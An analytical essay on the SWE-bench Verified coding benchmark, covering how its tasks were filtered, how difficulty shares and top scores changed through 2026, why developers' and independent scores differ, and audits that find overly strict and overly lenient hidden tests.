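The filtering roughly doubled the scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold resolved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) reports that SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 12.5% of the full benchmark and 22.4% of Verified.

OpenAI took the jump in scores as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark underestimated agents. But scores would also have risen if the annotators had simply removed the hard tasks.

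Based on its two scores, I estimate that GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the tasks that the annotators rejected. The annotators kept about 31.7% of the tasks they reviewed. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, they contributed 10.5 points to its 16% on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points came from the rejected 68.3%, which gives the 8%. The same calculation gives 8% for SWE-agent too. The rejected tasks were therefore much harder for agents, but many were solvable, and they accounted for about a third of GPT-4o's successes on the full benchmark. This fits OpenAI's own description of the filtering as probably overzealous.

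### Fairer, or merely easier?

SWE-bench Verified certainly has a larger share of easy tasks. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduces a related benchmark of JavaScript tasks with images, prints the shares based on the OpenAI annotators' time estimates:

| Estimated time to fix | Full SWE-bench (1,699 reviewed tasks) | SWE-bench Lite (231 labelled tasks) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
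| Less than 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| More than 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

To find out whether this shift explained the higher scores, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty band. An agent's overall score is the average of its pass rates in the four bands, weighted by each band's share of the tasks. A filter that only changes the mix of difficulties changes those shares but not the pass rates.

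Suppose an agent passes 30% of the tasks in the easiest band, 15% in the next, 3% in the third and none in the last. These rates are invented, but they give 16% on the full benchmark, which is GPT-4o's actual score. With SWE-bench Verified's mix of difficulties, the same rates give 19.7%. The score rises by nearly four points although the agent does no better on tasks of any given difficulty.

Removing impossible tasks, by contrast, raises the pass rate within a band even if the band's average difficulty for a human engineer stays the same.

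OpenAI ran GPT-4o with several open-source scaffolds and averaged the results. Pass rates within individual difficulty bands were higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the full benchmark, most clearly in the two easiest bands. On SWE-bench Lite, they appeared to be the same as on the full benchmark. Lite is a useful comparison because its difficulty mix is close to that of SWE-bench Verified, but its makers chose tasks mainly for being small and self-contained. If the higher pass rates on SWE-bench Verified came only from a shift towards easy tasks, Lite should have shown a similar increase.

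The shares in the table also limit how much the shift toward easier tasks could have raised GPT-4o's score. The easiest band grew by a factor of 1.58 (from 24.5% to 38.8%), and the other three shrank. If the pass rate in each band stayed the same, the score could have risen to at most 16% × 1.58 = 25.3%, and only if every task GPT-4o solved was in the easiest band. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, with a margin of error of about four points for a set of 500 tasks. The shift therefore explains at most nine of the 17 points gained, and probably about four.

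SWE-agent's results are weaker evidence. It scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, above the same limit, which for SWE-agent is 19.8%, but the gap is small enough to be chance. On Lite it scored 18.0%, below its limit of 19.2%.

### How far does this evidence go?

OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, so some of the differences are noise. There is also very little data on hard tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, so one extra success raises the pass rate there by more than two points. The longest band has only three tasks, so one extra success raises its pass rate by 33 points. OpenAI says the effect is clearest in the bands with the most tasks.

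A more basic problem is that the difficulty bands are wide and the labels are estimates. A filter could therefore raise the pass rate within a band by favouring its easier tasks, without making the tasks any fairer.

The evaluation organisation METR checked the estimates by having engineers complete six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four were labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, but Brand and Denain report that the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, both labelled one to four hours, took between two and three hours each.

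METR found the estimates too optimistic, though Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions and that it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain much of the gap. The estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and a newcomer may need an hour to find the right function. When METR timed people on issues from one of its own repositories, outside engineers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

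Estimates that are uniformly too low would not harm OpenAI's comparison, which uses the bands only to sort tasks. Uneven errors matter more, because if an "under 15 minutes" task can take anything from 8 to 84 minutes, a filter could select much easier tasks within the same band. The Lite result counts against this explanation, since Lite's rules favour small changes and its pass rates within bands still seemed not to move. But those rules do little to select for clear issues, and clarity is what OpenAI's annotators were judging.

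Unclear requests also complicate the comparison, because OpenAI's time estimates leave out the work of clarifying them. A vague request for a two-line change could count as a 15-minute task even though an agent had to guess what the two lines should do. Removing that task raises the pass rate in the easiest band whether the guess was hopeless or just difficult. So OpenAI's result shows that the filter removed tasks that were harder for agents than their labels implied. Many of these must have been impossible, like the scikit-learn task with the exact warning text, but the comparison doesn't show how many were only hard.

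The annotators may also have failed to ignore how clearly a task was described when they estimated its difficulty. *SWE-bench Multimodal* used the same four bands to label 100 of its own tasks, and reports that its annotators gave lower estimates when a task came with a detailed description or code for reproducing the bug. If OpenAI's annotators did the same, some of the apparent shift towards easy tasks reflects better descriptions of equally demanding work.

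The filtering most likely made the benchmark both fairer and easier, with fairness accounting for more of the rise in scores.

### Why the surviving tasks are small

OpenAI did not set out to favour easy tasks, and in its last step it deliberately kept as many as it could of those estimated to take more than an hour. If it kept all of them, the shares above imply these survival rates:

| Estimated time to fix | Reviewed tasks | Tasks that survived the review |
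|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | about 416 | about 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | about 906 | about 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | about 330 | about 13% |
| More than 4 hours | about 48 | about 6% |

Tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes were about four times as likely to survive the filtering as those estimated to take one to four hours. The requirements favor shorter tasks. If a user reports a crash and includes the code that causes it, the right outcome is usually obvious and the test can just run that code. But a new feature requires someone to choose its name, its default settings and the errors it raises. The issue often leaves these choices open, yet the developers' tests depend on some of them, so an annotator has good reason to object.

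Larger changes involve more of these choices, and a single objection was enough to remove a task. If each choice that the tests depend on had a 10% chance of drawing an objection, a task with one such choice would have a 90% chance of being kept, and a task with ten would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

SWE-bench was already fairly narrow before OpenAI's annotators narrowed it further, because the script that built it selected for small tasks. Brand and Denain point out that requiring a merged pull request that also changes the tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) introduces two automatically built benchmarks, drawn from 44 and 366 repositories, and finds the fixes in SWE-bench less complex than those in either one on every measure it used.

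### What is in SWE-bench Verified?

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain describe most SWE-bench Verified tasks as simple bug fixes. An estimated 39% of the tasks take less than 15 minutes, and another 52% take 15 minutes to an hour. Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours.

Gold patch sizes fit these labels well, which is some evidence that the annotators at least put the tasks in roughly the right order. The average patch changes 5 lines in the easiest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours. Excluding the three longest tasks, the overall average is about 14 lines. In the full benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues counted an average of 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. A few very large patches inflate that figure (the largest changes 5,888 lines and alone adds 2.6 lines to the average), but the filtering clearly removed many of the bigger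 changes.

Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 4%. An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain found that 78% of the changes modify only functions and no classes, the larger units of Python code. The average fix changes fewer than two functions.

OpenAI expects that a typical software engineer would fail even some of these simple tasks. The time estimates assume that the engineer finds the solution.

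The issue descriptions are also longer than real user requests usually are. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that real user requests average 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 in SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. Longer descriptions aren't necessarily clearer, but the difference suggests that agents get more information in benchmarks than they would from real users.

Nearly half the tasks come from Django. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together supply more than 80%, while the five smallest projects supply about 8%. An agent that improved by ten points on Django alone would gain almost five points overall.

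Most of this imbalance comes from the original benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* notes that two of the 12 projects already supplied over half of the original tasks. But Django's share was lower in the original, at 37% (850 of 2,294 tasks). OpenAI drew the tasks for review at random, so the increase probably comes from the annotators' decisions. Django's bug reports may be clearer than the other projects'.

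SWE-bench Verified also inherited the age of the original benchmark's tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old when Brand and Denain looked at them. One Django issue from 2019 is about moving a project from Python 2 to Python 3, a change that most programmers finished long ago. Brand and Denain add that the old code makes little use of newer Python features such as type hints. Old public issues are also more likely to be in a model's training data.

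### Are suggested fixes a flaw?

Some people who report a bug also say how to fix it. OpenAI's form had a question about whether an issue gave too little information, but none about whether it gave too much, so the filtering did not specifically target tasks whose issues described the fix.

Aleithan and colleagues consider solutions in the issue text a serious defect, which they call "solution leak". They looked at 251 patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 that had passed all the hidden tests on the full benchmark. Three of the researchers independently read each issue and compared the patch with the gold patch, then settled disagreements by discussion. For 82 patches (32.7%), they found the solution clearly set out in the issue description or the comments below it. In one SymPy issue, the user had included the exact code needed. Aleithan and colleagues argue that copying such an answer does not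 demonstrate any ability to solve problems.

Brand and Denain disagree. They regard suggested fixes as a normal feature of real bug reports, although one to bear in mind when interpreting scores. Such suggestions are common in open-source projects, and many projects' bug-report forms ask for them. In Brand and Denain's example, a SymPy issue, the suggestion differs slightly from the fix the developers merged, so an agent still had to do some thinking. Suggestions can also mislead an agent, as Xia and colleagues found in SWE-bench Lite.

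The 32.7% figure is a share of the tasks that one agent solved. Agents are more likely to solve a task when they are given the answer, so the share among all tasks is probably much lower. The figure also counts tasks whose solutions appear only in the comments. Aleithan and colleagues assume that models receive these comments, but Jimenez and colleagues withheld them from the models they tested. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) repeats the figure as if all the solutions were in the issue description.

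Brand and Denain are right that these tasks are realistic, and removing them would make the benchmark less like real maintenance work. But when an issue contains the exact patch, passing shows that the agent can recognise a good suggestion and apply it in the right place. It is little evidence that the agent could have found the bug's cause itself.

Leaked solutions do not explain why scores doubled on SWE-bench Verified. Aleithan and colleagues found them in 37 of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent solved (33.0%), almost the same share as on the full benchmark. Not counting those tasks as solved, SWE-agent's score still rises from 7% (169 of 2,294 tasks) on the full benchmark to 15% (75 of 500) on Verified.

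## How have the top scores risen since 2024?

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified went from about 33% in August 2024 to 97% by September 2026. It rose quickly until May 2025 and then more slowly. It stayed near 80% from November 2025 until April 2026, when it jumped to almost 94%.

The table lists the main increases. Developers measured most of these scores themselves. The last two come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results table kept by a company that tests other companies' models.

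| Date | Model | Score | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | Agentless scaffold |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 49% | |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 63.7% | 489 of the 500 tasks |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 72.7% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | 477 of the 500 tasks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | |
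| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | average of 5 runs |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 80.8% | average of 25 runs |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 93.9% | average of 5 runs |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 95.0% | independent test |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.0% | independent test |

### A fast rise, a standstill and a second rise

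In the first nine months, the top score rose by almost 40 points, and better models account for much of this. In October 2024, Anthropic ran several of its models with the same simple scaffold, which gave them a short prompt, a command line and a file editor and otherwise let them decide how to work. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's results, lists three scores reported at that time: 22% for Claude 3 Opus, 33% for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49% for the upgraded version. Because the scaffold was the same, the 27-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to the upgraded Sonnet came from the models.

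Anthropic compared the attempts and found that the upgraded model corrected itself more often and was less likely to repeat the same mistake. It was also persistent, with many successful runs taking hundreds of turns. The previous record was 45%, and no model had yet passed 50%.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 72.5% for the larger and more expensive Claude Opus 4.

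The top score rose only eight points over the next six months and then stopped rising. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report released with the model) gives the new model 80.8% and its predecessor 80.9%. Steel.dev lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, MiniMax M2.5 at 80.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%, so the best models from four companies were within about five tasks of one another.

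OpenAI pointed out the slowdown on 23 February 2026. It asked whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures, and stopped reporting the score.

Models became more efficient while the scores were flattening. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 beat the company's earlier model o3 by almost six points while writing 22% fewer tokens and making 45% fewer tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that at a medium effort setting, which limits how much work the model does on a task, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens.

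Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 6*, an online summary of the card's capabilities chapter, gives the model's score as 93.9%. Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks in an average run, down from about 96 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Codesota, which has errors in several of its earlier entries, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026. The size of the jump to Mythos Preview raises the question of whether the model had memorised answers, which a later section discusses.

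### Why published scores differ

The scores in the table come from separate experiments. Developers chose their own scaffolds and prompts, and some left out tasks. Independent tests of the same models usually produce lower scores.

In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran the leading models with mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold used for its "Bash Only" results. Willison (2026) reproduces the scores in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Vals AI used the same scaffold, and Epoch AI used its own.

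| Model | Developer's figure | SWE-bench team | Vals AI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.8% | 70.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% | |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | 74.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 79% |

The developers' figures are between two and seven points higher than the independent ones. The ranking of the models can also differ between independent tests. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about a point in the SWE-bench team's run, but lost by about two points in the other two. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% in one test and 75.8% in another with nominally the same scaffold, a difference of 15 tasks. The testers may have used different reasoning settings or versions of the scaffold, and some of the gap may be chance.

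Models do not always score higher with a more elaborate scaffold. Vals AI also ran two of the models in their developers' own coding products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent but 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The scores may have been lower in the products because they did less work on each task. They cost less than half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent and took about a quarter of the time.

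The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% instead of 80.8% when Anthropic told it to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before attempting a fix. Keenable's list uses the higher figure, which makes it a record there, although Opus 4.6 falls just short of the record in Anthropic's own comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasized checking its solutions thoroughly, and found that the same prompt did not help o3.

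### Several attempts at each task

Letting a model try a task several times and submitting only the best patch makes a much larger difference. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel with the Claude 4 models. It discarded patches that broke the repository's visible tests, and another model picked the most promising of the rest. Neither step used the hidden tests. Sonnet 4 rose from 72.7% to 80.2%, and Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4%. A system built on a May 2025 model could therefore reach 80% six months before Opus 4.5 did so with one attempt per task.

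Readers can easily confuse single-attempt scores with scores that draw on several attempts. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertised Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a score of 70.3%, which Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* attributes to parallel attempts and ranking. Sonnet 4's single-attempt score of 72.7% is about nine points above 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score, but only 2.4 points above the advertised one.

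Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on the benchmark 25 times and took the mean, which reduced the effect of luck without giving the model extra chances to succeed.

### Missing tasks

Some developers omitted tasks that would not run reliably on their machines. OpenAI omitted 23 when it tested GPT-5, and Epoch AI omits 16. Anthropic omitted 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but has since repaired the faulty tasks and used all 500.

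GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which means it resolved about 357. Its score on all 500 would have been between 71.4%, if it had failed the other 23, and 76.0%, if it had resolved them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on all 500, which is within that range, so the published figures alone do not prove that GPT-5 was ahead.

The true effect was probably small, though. Epoch AI calculated that dropping its own 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score in the SWE-bench team's test from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in that test, so they are not unusually hard as a group.

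The choice of denominator also explains why sources disagree about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Brand and Denain give 62.3%, where Anthropic reported 63.7%. The lower number is 63.7% of 489 tasks divided by 500, which counts the missing tasks as failures.

### When unchanged models score higher

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits, then retested important models. It reports that the same models performed "significantly" better. Epoch AI made all three changes at once and did not publish the size of the improvement, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

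The tools are a likely cause, since some models often failed to call the ones in Epoch AI's earlier scaffold. The new scaffold offers a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's format, which many other developers have also adopted.

A token limit can lower a score by forcing a model to submit unfinished work. Epoch AI now allows two million new tokens per task, plus 20 million that the model rereads from earlier in the conversation. The second limit has to be large because each step sends the whole conversation back to the model. Models rarely reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

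Repairs to the test environments could also have raised scores. In 2024, Anthropic found that its model had failed some tasks despite behaving correctly, because of set-up faults or because the system had tried to install a patch twice.

Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results obtained after the upgrade. A single line joining the old and new results would show a jump in February 2026 that new models did not cause.

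### The rise on a single scaffold

The cleanest record of the rise is Vals AI's series of scores with mini-SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench's website, this scaffold had about 100 lines of Python and scored 65% when it came out in July 2025. Vals AI set the token limit as high as possible and left each model's other settings at the developer's defaults.

The table shows some of its results, including the share of tasks resolved in each of the annotators' difficulty bands except the longest, which has only three tasks.

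| Model | All tasks | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | $1.92 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | 93% | 92% | 83% | $0.02 |
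| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 96% | 92% | 86% | $0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 96% | 95% | 93% | $2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | $1.29 |

The standstill also appears in this series, where Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 78.8%. Different scaffolds therefore cannot have caused the standstill, though they did affect the scores at which it occurred. The second rise looks more gradual than in the developers' figures, partly because the series does not include Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 82.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, and Opus 5 scored 97.0%.

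Between GPT-5 and Opus 5, the score rose by 28 points, or 140 tasks. About 84 of those were tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, because that band is the largest and GPT-5 still failed a third of it. The success rate rose by far the most on one-to-four-hour tasks, from 26% to 90%, but there are only 42 of them, so they added about 27 successes. The easiest band added about as many.

Most of the progress on the 42 harder tasks came late. GPT-5 resolved 11 of them, Opus 4.5 resolved 17 and Opus 5 resolved 38. When the overall score had almost stopped rising, the best models were still failing more than half of these tasks.

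By the end of the series, the difficulty ratings no longer predict which tasks a model will fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved every task rated at more than an hour, including the three longest, but failed 18 shorter ones. Opus 5 failed four of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band and about as many of the easiest ones. A narrow test can make even a five-line fix fail, so these failures may have more to do with the tests than with the difficulty of the programming.

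### Cheap and open-weight models

High scores also became much cheaper. Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, and running all 500 tasks cost about $525 at Vals AI's average price per task. GLM 5.3 Flash later scored 92.0% for about $10, but it took over an hour per task. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.0% for about $20 and took between three and four minutes per task.

The top models also differ greatly in cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three tasks of Opus 5 at about a thirteenth of the cost. It used roughly 760,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.1 million for Opus 5, so most of the saving came from a lower price per token.

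Several of the cheaper models come from Chinese developers that usually release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the SWE-bench team's February 2026 test, Willison counted four Chinese developers among the top ten, and MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind the leader. By September, ten models in Vals AI's table had passed 90%, four of them from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

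DeepSeek's open model is second in Vals AI's table, and the top seven models are within two points of one another. Vals AI still describes a "clear trend" for closed models to do better than open ones, which may hold for its older results but doesn't describe the top of the table well.

### Who still reports the score?

Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Its table, updated on 1 September 2026, remains online. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

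Developers' announcements have also shifted to newer coding tests. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* cites Frontier-Bench, CursorBench and FrontierCode, but not SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic still included a SWE-bench Verified score in the system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, after OpenAI had stopped reporting the score (*Section 6*).

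## How many flawed tasks did the filtering miss?

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit that implies at least 82 (16.4%) of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated 5–10%. Both audits examined only tasks that AI systems had trouble with and looked mainly for tests that reject correct solutions. Other researchers have since found many tests that accept incorrect solutions.

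### Two audits of the hard tasks

Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid because of an unclear description or an overly restrictive test. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They got the upper figure of 10% by assuming that tasks solved by only one or two of the five submissions were invalid at the same rate.

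Brand and Denain deliberately judged tasks strictly, because they wanted an upper bound on how many were invalid. For example, one issue reports a failure with negative hours, but the task's tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as invalid, although many programmers would have fixed both at once.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable person or model.

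The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them, though people often misquote it as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so that is the apparent ceiling.

The record was 80.9%, near this ceiling, when OpenAI published the audit. Claude Opus 5 later exceeded the ceiling, failing only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Very few of them can have been strictly impossible, though a model may have passed some because it had seen the answers in training.

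Outsiders cannot check the count task by task. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its finding without identifying the tasks it had judged flawed.

### Why the estimates differ

OpenAI's group of tasks was 1.6 times as large as Brand and Denain's, and its fault rate was 1.7 times as high, so the two differences contribute about equally to the gap between 6% and 16.4%. If 59.4% of Brand and Denain's 85 tasks were faulty, they would make up 10% of the benchmark, the top of Brand and Denain's range.

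The higher fault rate in OpenAI's group is the more surprising difference. Five different systems had all failed the 85 tasks, while o3 may have solved some of OpenAI's 138 in many of its runs, so one would expect a smaller share of OpenAI's tasks to be broken. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, since a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Brand and Denain also say they were not lenient.

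The reviewers are probably the main reason. Six engineers will find faults that two people overlook, especially if they can study a strong model's failed attempts. They may also raise more objections to a sound task, so it matters that OpenAI had a second team check the objections.

### A missing function name and two missing issues

Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 have narrow tests (35.5% of all audited tasks), 26 have wide tests (18.8%), and 7 have miscellaneous faults (5.1%).

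OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551, the request for diagrams that use type hints. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The user gives it a class whose constructor contains `a: str = None`, meaning that `a` should be text and is empty by default. Pyreverse ignores the hint, and the user wants the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

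An agent could solve this by changing the code that works out each variable's type, either within an existing function or in a new one with any name. But one of the hidden test files contains this line:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Python runs this line before any of the tests in the file, so they all fail if the agent has not added a function called `get_annotation` in exactly that place. The task would then count as unresolved even if the diagrams were perfect. The script that built SWE-bench was meant to discard tasks with such errors, but it missed this one.

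The wide test comes from sympy-18199. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The user's example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, which should include 0 among its answers because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

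A programmer can fix this by checking whether *a* is divisible by *p*. The developers' pull request did much more, because it closed three issues about the same function. Among other things, it made the function work when *p* is not prime, which usually requires solving the equation separately for each prime power that divides *p* and then combining the results. The task description contains only the issue about zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

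An agent that guessed better might pass the Pylint test, since `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name, but to pass the SymPy tests it would have to do substantial mathematical work that wasn't requested.

### Faults among the easier tasks

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently, but these can be faulty too. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable choices, and nearly every agent happens to make that choice, the flaw goes unnoticed until an agent chooses differently.

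Two later studies covered all 500 tasks. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared each issue with the pull request that resolved it, including the discussions around both, and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). In 22 of these, the pull request did more than the issue asked, as in the SymPy case. In 18, the users or developers settled important details only in later discussion. In 30, the developers' fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, so the tests may treat faulty behaviour as correct. Some tasks had more than one problem.

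Mismatches were most common among the tasks that agents found hardest. Wang and colleagues found them in 14 of the 34 tasks (41%) that none of 131 agents had solved, and in 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu found a similar pattern using two AI judges, which flagged 117 tasks for overly strict tests. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 25% of those rated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of those rated at more than an hour. At least 35 of the 117 flagged tasks are not among OpenAI's 82.

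| Review | Tasks examined | Found faulty | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five systems had failed | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500, by hand | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500, with AI judges | 117 | 23.4% |

These reviews used different definitions of a fault. Wang and colleagues found only one task whose test requires exact wording that the issue doesn't give. Aggarwal and Hu's judges objected whenever a test accepted only one of several valid choices, and they rated 78 of their 117 cases as mild, so I don't read the highest figure as the share of tasks that are practically impossible.

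The judges also flagged 4 of the 94 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had set aside as known to be fine. In all four, the test did require something the issue didn't specify, such as the order of items in a list. Nearly all the top agents passed anyway, so the flaw hardly affected their scores.

### Do the strict tests really reject correct patches?

The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks. Difficulty cannot account for all of this gap, because it remains above 50 percentage points within each band of estimated difficulty.

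To test this more directly, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' strict requirements, then regraded patches that had failed. A loosened test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the developers' fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, 61% now passed all the tests.

In one of these tasks, a user asks that Pylint follow a common standard for where to store data, rather than use a folder of its own. The issue says the standard puts such data under `~/.local/share`, but the original test requires the standard's cache folder. An agent that puts the data where the issue says will therefore fail. None of the 30 submissions solved the task with the original test, and all 30 passed with the loosened one.

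Looser tests also let more wrong patches through, so some of the 61% are probably not real solutions. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. The strict tests seem to reject many correct patches, but 61% is an upper bound.

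### Tests that accept wrong patches

A weak test, by contrast, raises the score. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examines 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the hidden tests. The researchers first ran the developers' own tests that the benchmark leaves out. Even after they excluded unreliable tests and code formatting rules, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one of them.

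The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new tests that would pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify what the program should do.

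Together, the two steps give an estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in the abstract). This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The undecided cases are also evidence that many task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified are vague, even though three people approved each one.

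Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and manually checked the cases where an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. They found that the original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

Their opening example comes from Seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The task is in SWE-bench Lite but not in SWE-bench Verified. Seaborn's function for fitting a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values crashed when some values were missing. The hidden test uses data in which both *x* and *y* have gaps. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists end up with different lengths. The patch passes the test but fails when only *x* has a gap, which is common in real data.

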